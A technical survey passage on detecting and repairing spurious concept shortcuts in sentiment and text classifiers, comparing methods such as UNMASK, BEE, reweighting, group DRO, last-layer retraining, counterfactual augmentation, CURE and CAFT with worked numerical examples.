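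Labelling every review twice and keeping only those whose labels match removes unstable answers. If each pass were independently wrong on 10% of reviews, the two would agree on 82% of them, and only 1.2% of the agreed labels would be wrong. A consistent mistake, such as treating every mention of a waiter as a mention of service, would appear in both passes and remain in the data. The filter probably also discards many reviews that mention the concept only faintly, which makes the remaining test reviews clearer than ordinary ones.

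### What 10% wrong labels do

Suppose an annotator gets the concept wrong for a random 10% of each group in the aligned test set of 1,000 reviews from earlier. Of the 50 negative reviews that mention the concept, 45 keep the right label. But 45 of the 450 negative reviews that don't mention it now join them, so half of the measured group doesn't belong there. For the partly reliant model, the accuracy of this group is

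(45 × 60% + 45 × 96%) / 90 = 78%.

The large group hardly changes:

(405 × 96% + 5 × 60%) / 410 = 95.6%.

| | Correct concept labels | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, mentions the concept | 98% | 97.7% |
| Negative, mentions the concept | 60% | 78% |
| Positive, does not mention it | 70% | 84% |
| Negative, does not mention it | 96% | 95.6% |
| **Group-balanced accuracy** | 81% | 88.8% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 60% | 78% |
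| **Bias@C** | 64 points | 31.2 points |

If an annotator is right 90% of the time, the measured bias is only about half of the actual bias. Overall accuracy and per-class average accuracy stay the same, because the annotator's errors only move reviews between groups with the same rating. The concept-only model, which does not use sentiment, would have a measured group-balanced accuracy of 74% instead of 50%.

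Labelling errors inflate the worst group's measured accuracy this much because the counterexamples are rare. If all four groups had 250 reviews, the same error rate would raise it only from 60% to 63.6%. Downsampling after the annotation doesn't help, since the small groups already contain reviews that don't belong in them. Reading the 90 reviews in the measured group and removing the 45 that don't mention the concept works better, and brings the expected accuracy back to 60%.

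Real annotation errors may not be random. If the annotator mostly misses mentions that are too faint to trigger the shortcut, the small group loses reviews that the model gets right, which would lower the model's measured accuracy on that group.

### Executable rules and UNMASK

A researcher can also label a concept with an automatic rule, such as "true if the review contains *decor*, *music* or *view*". The rule takes almost no effort to apply and always gives the same answer for the same review. However, it misses reviews that mention only candlelight and wrongly counts reviews that say "in my view".

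Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model write rules like this and then tested whether a classifier depended on the patterns they describe. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a Python expression that is true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the expressions, and near-duplicates are merged.
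2. A program runs the expressions on 5,000 texts and uses Fisher's exact test to find patterns that go with a label. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present, and the result must hold up on texts set aside for this purpose. The ten best patterns go forward.
3. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on texts that have the pattern but a different true label.
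4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The expression confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the edits significantly lower its probability for the associated label, by more than three percentage points on average.

In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. A full run on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, cost $9.54 in model fees.

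#### Sentence pairs and toxic comments

On MultiNLI, the procedure reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns, including known ones such as shared words and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of the label "follows" by 15 percentage points.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.0) combined words like "always" in one sentence with words like "never" in the other, but the test did not show that either model used it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation need not lead to a shortcut, but the test could easily have missed a real effect. The average drop was 7.4 points, well above the threshold, and the test had only 27 edited pairs and an estimated power of 0.34. A better example of a correlation that need not lead to a shortcut is a pattern that pairs words such as "there" and "is"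 with "no" or "none". BERT used it, but RoBERTa showed almost no response over 78 pairs.

The second dataset, CivilComments, contains about 269,000 online training comments labelled as toxic or not. Both models used all ten patterns found there. Six of the patterns contained identity words. Together, these covered all the identities that human annotators had marked except male and female, or six of the eight. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. It seems odd to call these words spurious, since an insult is good evidence that a comment is toxic. The edits can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

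Ravuru and Srivastava then used the rules as group labels to retrain BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 58.97% to 71.84%, about the same as the 70.1% an earlier study reached with human labels. Groups based on single words that passed the same statistical tests gave 68.19%. But with a different training method, a plain list of associated words did better than UNMASK's rules (69.34% against 65.96%). Calculating these worst-group accuracies still required human group labels, although training did not.

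The researchers also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, which contains chosen and rejected answers to prompts. They found links with length, formatting and apologies, but didn't test whether any model used them.

#### Why it found nothing in sentiment data

On two sets of film reviews, IMDB and the shorter SST-2, all the patterns consisted mainly of opinion words such as "excellent" and "worst". Eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2 had enough examples for the editing test. BERT used none of them, and the average change in probability was below one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to measure.

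We can't conclude much about concept shortcuts from this result, because none of the candidates was a topic like music, for which Zhou and colleagues found a high Bias@C on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't find shortcuts based on topic, meaning or style, since these can't be written as exact rules. The religious keywords it found in CivilComments suggest that it can catch a topic with a small, fixed vocabulary, but ambiance is harder because its vocabulary is much larger.

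### Groups inferred from clusters or errors

Other methods infer groups without naming a concept. Some cluster the model's internal representations of the training examples and treat each cluster as a group. The clusters have no names, so a researcher has to read the reviews to find out whether a cluster is about ambiance, sarcasm or something else. *Spread Spurious Attribute* uses a small set of examples with human group labels to predict the missing attribute for the others, so its groups have a known meaning.

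A model's errors can also help identify the groups. If the model relies on a shortcut, its errors should include many counterexamples, so several methods first train a strongly biased model and then split each class into correctly and incorrectly classified examples. In the test set of 1,000 reviews, the partly reliant model makes 62 errors, of which 35 are counterexamples and 27 are ordinary mistakes. It classifies the other 65 of the 100 counterexamples correctly, so looking at its errors would not find them. A more biased model would separate the groups better.

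Groups like these can be useful for training, as the next section describes, but they are a poor basis for evaluating the same model, because its accuracy on the reviews it got wrong is 0% by definition, whether or not it relies on a shortcut.

### Shortcuts that cause no validation errors

Searching through errors can't reveal a shortcut when the validation set contains no counterexamples to it. Suppose a developer sets aside part of the two-sided training set for validation, where ambiance perfectly separates high ratings from low ones. With two labels, a model that relies only on ambiance gets all of these reviews right, so there are no errors to examine. If a model does make a few errors, the shortcut didn't cause them, so they don't help diagnose it. B2T, a method that looks for concepts that are unusually common among misclassified validation examples, has this weakness.

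Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) look for the shortcut in the classifier's weights instead, in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*. Their method, BEE, uses an existing model to turn whole texts and short phrases into vectors (embeddings) in the same space. They train a linear classifier on the text vectors, with one weight vector per class. Each weight vector starts as the embedding of the class name, and training moves it towards whatever helps predict the class, including spurious concepts.

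They then extract phrases from the training texts and use a language model and a dictionary database to remove those related to the classes. Each remaining concept c gets a score for class k:

score = w(k) · e(c) − the lowest value of w(j) · e(c) over all classes j.

Here w(k) is the trained weight vector and e(c) is the concept's embedding. The product is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, so a high score means the concept favours class k over at least one other class. The highest-scoring concepts are the candidates for spurious correlations. Chew and colleagues' spurious score serves a similar purpose for single words.

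BEE is most clearly useful for combinations that validation sets are unlikely to contain. It linked firefighters to the class "fire truck" in an image classifier. The classifier recognised every generated picture of a peafowl alone, but only 5.3% of the generated pictures of a peafowl with firefighters. In medical notes, BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note lowered the classifier's recall for notes with a finding by 2.2%, a small but real effect.

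Păduraru and colleagues also removed all the counterexamples from the CivilComments training data. Ordinary training then gave a worst-group accuracy of 18.6%. Discouraging the classifier from using the concepts BEE found raised this to 31.3%, while doing the same with random unrelated concepts gave only 19.1%. BEE must therefore have found concepts that mattered, though the low accuracy suggests that much of the problem remained.

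For reviews, the difficult step would be removing the phrases related to the classes. "Cosy atmosphere" both mentions ambiance and praises it, so a high score for the phrase wouldn't show which of the two the classifier had learned. BEE also examines a linear classifier on fixed embeddings, so its findings may not carry over to a fully fine-tuned language model. It only names suspected shortcuts, so the developer still has to find or write counterexamples to measure how many errors each one causes.

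### Concepts nobody thought to label

Suppose a developer labels ambiance carefully, but the model relies on mentions of price. In each of the four ambiance groups, 90% of the test reviews fit the price correlation. The model gets 97% of those right and 65% of the price counterexamples, so its accuracy in every ambiance group is

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 65% = 93.8%.

Group-balanced accuracy and worst-group accuracy are both 93.8%, and Bias@C for ambiance is zero. These figures don't show the 35% error rate on the price counterexamples. If those counterexamples were concentrated in one ambiance group, that group would have lower accuracy, but the developer might then blame ambiance instead of price.

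A good group score applies only to the concepts that define the groups, so a report should name them. Choosing the most frequent concepts, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a sensible start, but it can miss rare cues that do a lot of damage, such as the actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in film reviews.

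## How well repairs restore accuracy on the counterexamples

Rebalancing the training data requires a concept label for every review, while retraining the last layer requires labels for only a small set. Some newer methods need only the name of the concept, or not even that. Measuring a repair's effect usually requires concept labels too, often from the same annotator. If that annotator misses reviews that mention ambiance only faintly, a repair based on its labels doesn't correct for those reviews, and a test based on the same labels doesn't count them as ambiance reviews, so the repair can look more effective than it is.

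### Downsampling and reweighting

The smallest groups in the invented dataset with a correlation of 0.72 have 280 reviews each. Downsampling keeps 280 reviews from every group, which removes the correlation but discards 72% of the data. Reweighting keeps every review and multiplies its loss by

w(y, c) = P(y) · P(c) / P(y, c).

Here P(y, c) is the group's share of the training data, and P(y) and P(c) are the shares of its label and its concept status. The numerator is the share the group would have if label and concept were unrelated.

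| Group | Reviews | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiance, rated 3–4 | 1,720 | 25% | 43% | 0.58 |
| Ambiance, rated 0–2 | 280 | 25% | 7% | 3.57 |
| No ambiance, rated 3–4 | 280 | 25% | 7% | 3.57 |
| No ambiance, rated 0–2 | 1,720 | 25% | 43% | 0.58 |

Each group now has a total weight of 1,000. After weighting, the concept agrees with the label half the time, so its best weight in the two-feature model is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The sentiment cue keeps its weight of 1.73.

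Reweighting makes the average loss less precise because a few reviews have a large influence. If losses vary equally in every group, the weighted average over these 4,000 reviews is about as precise as an ordinary average over 1,930. If only 1% of the reviews broke the correlation, each counterexample would have a weight of 50, and the weighted average would be about as precise as an ordinary average over 160 reviews. On CEBaB-Spurious, where food mentions go with high ratings, Feder and colleagues found that reweighting raised accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.68.

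Large networks can also memorise the heavily weighted examples. Zhang balanced the groups in several benchmarks by sampling rare examples more often or weighting them more heavily. On CivilComments and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply as training went on. Downsampling is often steadier, even though it leaves less data. When balancing labels instead of groups, Zhang got better results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by discarding part of the larger class and then sampling the smaller one more often.

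### Why an empty group defeats reweighting

The one-sided filter from earlier leaves no low-rated ambiance reviews. The formula gives high-rated ambiance reviews a weight of 0.68, other high-rated reviews 1.14, and low-rated reviews 0.80. If label and concept were unrelated, the low-rated ambiance group would have a total weight of about 573, but it has no reviews to weight. Every ambiance review in the training data still has a high rating, whatever weights the developer chooses.

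With the two-sided filter, the weights are 0.39 for ambiance reviews and 0.61 for the rest. The rule "ambiance means a high rating" still fits every review, so reweighting does not push the model to use sentiment instead. Downsampling also fails, because it would cut every group to the size of the smallest, which is empty. The developer has to find or write the missing reviews, or restrict which features the model can use.

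### Training on the worst group

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method behind Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training, adjusts them according to where the model is currently doing badly. It minimises the largest group loss:

minimum over models of maximum over g of L(g),

where L(g) is the average loss in group g. The usual algorithm gives each group a share q(g) of the training weight. At each step, it multiplies q(g) by exp(η · L(g)), where η is a step size, rescales the shares to add up to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss. Suppose four groups start with 25% each, η is 0.5, and the loss is 0.1 in the two groups that fit the correlation and 2.0 in the two groups of counterexamples. After one step, each group of counterexamples has 36% of the weight and each of the others has 14%.

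Group DRO greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but memorisation also limits it. Once a model fits every training group almost perfectly, all the group losses are near zero, and changing the groups' weights has little effect. A group with no training examples has no loss, so it drops out of the maximum group loss that the method minimises.

Feder and colleagues tested repairs on medical notes, where the spurious feature was which clinician wrote the note. Group DRO and reweighting both helped on notes from other hospitals, but adding rewritten notes helped substantially more, raising precision by over 7 points and recall by over 8 compared with ordinary training. Hospital records identify the clinicians, so this result doesn't depend on a language model's concept labels. Feder and colleagues report no group DRO result for restaurant reviews.

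### Giving the shortcut its own model

He (2022), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, describes a method from 2019 that first trains a biased classifier on the spurious feature alone. The main model then trains alongside it, so that their combined prediction fits the labels:

p(y | x) ∝ p_bias(y | c) · p_main(y | x).

At test time, the developer uses only the main model. In the two-feature model, a concept that agrees with the label 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 in the biased classifier, so the main model needs no weight on it. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but it requires the developer to guess how strongly an instruction will act.

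With BERT trained on MultiNLI, this method raised the F1 score from 36.4 to 57.7 on sentence pairs that share many words but where one sentence does not follow from the other. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. Reaching 57.7 required hand-picked features, and two rougher descriptions of the bias gave only about 48. The method fails when there are two labels and the concept always agrees with the label, because the biased classifier can then fit every training label and leave the main model nothing to learn.

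### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining needs group labels for only a small held-out set. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual, freezes everything except the final classification layer, and trains a new one on the held-out reviews. In the original version, called deep feature reweighting, all groups are equally common in that set. The method assumes that the model learned about both sentiment and the concept during ordinary training, and that the final layer gives too much weight to the concept. This assumption mostly holds for Chew and colleagues' "book" and "movie" model, since a new final layer recovered most of its lost accuracy.

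Earlier researchers had reported gains from last-layer retraining even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected neural collapse, in which training examples of the same class end up with nearly identical representations, but found little sign of it in normal training runs. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out sets. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

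Some versions achieve this balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

β(y) · exp(−γ · p),

where β(y) evens out the labels, p is the probability that the original model gives to the correct label, and γ controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. Suppose 10% of the held-out reviews are counterexamples with p = 0.30, the others have p = 0.95, and the labels are balanced. With γ = 3, the counterexamples get 44% of the weight. Sarcastic or mislabelled reviews also tend to have a low p, so they gain weight whether or not they break the correlation.

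Hill and colleagues expect the older version, with equal groups, to remain the upper limit for versions without group labels. On MultiNLI, where the classes were already balanced, ordinary training did better than any retraining without group labels. In these benchmarks, the repair and the test use the same kind of group labels. This is harmless for Waterbirds, whose makers pasted in the backgrounds themselves, but it would matter for a concept like ambiance.

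### Adding machine-written reviews

Zhou and colleagues rebalanced their data by having ChatGPT write the missing reviews. If too few of the food reviews are negative, they ask ChatGPT to add a mention of food to other negative reviews without changing the sentiment. In their example, ChatGPT adds a sentence about a small cafe with limited choices to a complaint about a zoo. They repeat this until the labels are balanced among food reviews.

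They compared this with downsampling and with masking the ten words most strongly associated with each concept. The DistilBERT comparison covers the eight sentiment concepts with a Bias@C above 1 on the original data, and the Llama comparison covers ten. The table gives averages over the concepts.

| Training data | Absolute Bias@C, DistilBERT | Accuracy with concept, DistilBERT (%) | Absolute Bias@C, Llama 2 7B |
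|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 79.2 | 4.19 |
| Downsampled | 3.43 | 79.4 | 3.91 |
| Machine-written reviews added | 2.74 | 80.4 | 2.90 |
| Ten words masked | 4.41 | 79.6 | 2.98 |

(The paper gives 3.43 for downsampling, but its individual scores average 3.39.)

For DistilBERT, nearly half of the improvement from machine-written reviews comes from music in film reviews, where Bias@C fell from 12.07 to 4.05. Before the repair, the model was about 8.7 points less accurate on the counterexamples, which are negative reviews that mention music, than on other negative reviews. Afterwards, it was about 0.6 points more accurate on them. Excluding music from the average, Bias@C is 2.78 for downsampling and 2.55 for machine-written reviews, which is too close to say which works better. For shoe colour, all three repairs increased the bias.

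Zhou and colleagues describe the Llama results as similar, but for Llama, masking ten words worked almost as well as adding reviews. For music, rebalancing raised Llama's bias from 5.35 to 8.56 with downsampling and to 8.01 with machine-written reviews, while masking lowered it to 2.68.

For all eight DistilBERT results, ChatGPT wrote the new reviews and supplied the concept labels used both to balance the training data and to divide the test set. The Llama comparison includes two concepts with human labels, food and service in CEBaB. Machine-written reviews cut the absolute Bias@C from 3.04 to 1.83 for food and from 3.44 to 0.21 for service, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend entirely on ChatGPT's labels. Neither comparison includes ambiance.

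These repairs also started from the original datasets, where every group had some reviews, rather than the filtered ones. Unlike reweighting, machine-written reviews could in principle fill an empty group, but this experiment doesn't test that.

#### Matching reviews before rewriting them

Feder and colleagues guide the rewriting more carefully. Their method, CATO, matches a review with others that are similar in respects such as overall rating but differ from it in whether they mention food. A language model then rewrites the original review to resemble its matches, and the training data include both versions with the same rating. The matching is meant to keep the language model from also changing features that correlate with food mentions.

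| Training method | Accuracy on CEBaB | Accuracy on CEBaB-Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Extra reviews from a language model, no matching | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Extra reviews from matched pairs | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO | 0.84 | 0.75 |

CATO recovered 11 of the 21 accuracy points that ordinary training lost, while reweighting recovered 4. Adding reviews that a language model wrote without guidance slightly lowered accuracy, so more text alone doesn't explain CATO's gain.

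Feder and colleagues use error bounds to explain why adding counterfactuals works better than reweighting. The bound for reweighting grows as the label and concept become more strongly related. The bound for added counterfactuals doesn't include that factor, but it does include a penalty for how much the rewritten texts differ from real ones. In simulations with artificial data, reweighting did better only when the rewrites were very inaccurate.

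The food labels in this experiment come from human votes, and the main score is accuracy on ratings, which is less sensitive to labelling errors than Bias@C. But the same food labels defined the correlation and guided the repair. The classifier was simple and trained on fewer than 1,755 reviews, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a fine-tuned language model. CATO also has difficulty with empty groups, because it needs low-rated food reviews to match with low-rated reviews without food.

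### What edited reviews can miss

Researchers have more experience with another kind of edit, which changes the label and leaves the topic alone. A model trained on pairs of original and edited texts should learn to ignore the topic without anyone having to name it. Joshi and He (2021) found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that the model can also learn to ignore genuine evidence.

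A toy example in He's 2022 talk shows how. The original data consist of "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). An editor adds "The book is not good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive). A naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word separately, then has these weights:

| Training data | book | movie | good | boring | fascinating | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
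| Original pair | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| With edited versions | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The edits remove the shortcut through "book" and "movie". But the editor happened to leave "good" unchanged, so it now appears once in a positive sentence and once in a negative one, and its weight is also zero. The classifier gives no weight to anything the editor left unchanged. Joshi and He prove a similar result for a linear model, which can do worse than with no edits when the edits change too little of the genuine evidence.

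Their experiments with RoBERTa on sentence pairs are consistent with this. A model trained on examples whose edits only inserted words scored 55.0% on pairs edited by negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. It scored higher than the second model on new pairs with inserted words (79.3% against 74.9%). Training on several kinds of edits gave better results on a different dataset.

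Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Workers often turned a matching pair into a contradiction by inserting "not" or a similar word. Among examples with a negation word, the share labelled "contradiction" rose from 52% in the original data to 66% in the edited data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already found that edited sentence pairs were no more useful than a similar number of new ones, and that they could make a model less robust on difficult tests.

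Zhou and colleagues' edits avoid the problem with "good" because they add the topic and keep the opinion. However, if ChatGPT adds food to complaints in a recognisable style, perhaps as a flat sentence at the end, the model could learn to associate that style with negative reviews and still treat ordinary mentions of food as praise. Bias@C fell on ordinary test reviews, which suggests that the models learned more than the style of the edits. For shoe style, though, it fell only from 11.56 to 9.16.

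### Removing the concept from the model's representations

A developer can also leave the reviews alone and try to stop the model from using the concept. Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, start with a frozen language model's representation x of each review. A concept classifier learns to predict the review's concept from x. A small network called the extractor then turns x into a new representation x′ and trains on the loss

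D(concept prediction from x′, uniform) + λ · ‖R(x′) − x‖².

The first term measures how far the concept classifier's prediction is from giving every concept equal probability, so it is smallest when the classifier can't identify the review's concept. The second term uses another network, R, to reconstruct x from x′, which should prevent the extractor from deleting sentiment along with the concept. Finally, a third network learns to give x and x′ similar representations while the sentiment classifier trains on that network's output for x.

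The two terms conflict. If R could reconstruct x perfectly, x′ would still contain the concept, but in a form that this classifier couldn't detect. Kocak and colleagues argue that the terms are compatible because training converges, but the extractor could also have converged on a compromise between them. The second term is clearly useful in practice, since removing it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on balanced Yelp reviews from 91.5% to 79.8%.

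| Accuracy (%) | Biased test, ordinary → CURE | Balanced test, ordinary → CURE |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 84.0 → 85.5 | 81.7 → 84.0 |
| IMDB, MPNet | 87.3 → 88.8 | 79.3 → 81.5 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 88.5 → 89.7 | 78.8 → 83.5 |
| Yelp, DistilBERT | 94.8 → 95.3 | 89.8 → 92.0 |
| Yelp, MPNet | 92.8 → 95.0 | 89.0 → 90.8 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 93.8 → 94.8 | 89.3 → 91.5 |

CURE improved accuracy by an average of 2.6 points on the balanced tests and 1.3 points on the biased ones. About half of the gain therefore appears even where the shortcut still works, and could come from something other than removing it. (The abstract's "+10 points" is the change in F1 for RoBERTa on IMDB, where accuracy rose by less than 5 points.)

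The balanced test is also a weak measure of accuracy on counterexamples. Kocak and colleagues trained on reviews with the concepts most closely tied to the label and tested on reviews with the concepts least tied to it. A model that had learned "humour means positive" would be tested mostly on reviews about other topics, with few complaints about unfunny comedies. The researchers trained the concept classifier on GPT-4o's concept labels and used the same labels to choose the reviews for each test, though they call the method unsupervised. In a separate check, people rated those labels as plausible.

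#### Ablating a direction during fine-tuning

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* introduces a simpler kind of removal called CAFT. The developer uses interpretability tools to find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the unwanted concept. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction, fine-tuning replaces each activation h with

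h − (h · d) d,

which removes the part of h that lies along d. The model can't reduce its loss through that direction, so it has to learn from others. In the two-feature model, this amounts to deleting c, which leaves the sentiment cue with a weight of 1.73 even if the concept always agrees with the label.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports that CAFT can reduce sensitivity to spurious cues present in all of the fine-tuning data, which makes it one of the few repairs that could work with empty groups. An earlier version, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, 2025), reports that ablation eliminated the spurious correlation in a task about gender bias. On a second task, where the model had to answer one of two multiple-choice questions and ignore the other, ablation succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios.

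Those tasks involve cues that a model can ignore without losing accuracy. Ambiance is harder, because the model needs to recognise it to understand a complaint about the music. If the same direction carries both the topic and part of the opinion, ablating it removes evidence of the opinion, as happened when Joshi and colleagues removed a necessary feature from a model's representation.

### Repairs that need no concept name

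Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make the same objection to ablation, and argue that a repair should remove the correlation rather than the concept. Their method, GRASP, finds the suspicious direction in the weights of an ordinary LoRA fine-tune, so nobody has to name the concept. It then trains again and removes the part of each gradient that would make the model rely more on that direction. This leaves the pre-trained model's existing use of the direction in place. For ambiance, GRASP could preserve how the model handles unpleasant music while preventing it from learning to treat any mention of music as positive. They tested the method on insecure code, bad medical advice and political bias, but not on sentiment.

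Yu and colleagues compare the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same review. Their causal fine-tuning has three parts:

1. One network extracts what the two versions' representations have in common. Its loss penalises differences between the two extracts and rewards variety across reviews, so that it can't simply give every review the same output. The result, C, should contain the stable evidence of sentiment.
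2. Another network summarises the model's word embeddings in a vector Φ, which should contain surface cues such as an inserted string.
3. The classifier predicts the label from C and Φ, but it uses Φ from 20 randomly chosen reviews in the same batch and averages the predictions. A string in one review then has little influence through Φ on that review's label.

None of this requires group labels, and the researchers inserted the cues themselves, so the test doesn't depend on an annotator. The table shows accuracy on counterexamples, estimated from the scores at 90% and 10% agreement, as was done earlier for ordinary fine-tuning. Weight averaging, a technique from 2018, averages the model's weights from several points in training.

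| Inserted cue | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Causal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source strings | 31% | 42% | 44% |
| Common words, Yelp | 44% | 59% | 54% |
| Common words, Amazon | 44% | 56% | 52% |

Causal fine-tuning made the model clearly more accurate on counterexamples and about one or two points less accurate on reviews that fit the cue. It still got roughly half of the counterexamples wrong, and weight averaging did better in two of the three tests despite using no theory of causes. When Yu and colleagues made the common-word cue stronger in the Amazon reviews, causal fine-tuning moved ahead by at most 1.3 points on the test with 10% agreement.

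To test whether the gain came from comparing the two versions of the model, they gave the method two copies of the fine-tuned representation instead. Its scores fell to almost exactly those of ordinary fine-tuning. With enough training data, ordinary fine-tuning caught up with the full method, probably because the larger training sets contained more counterexamples.
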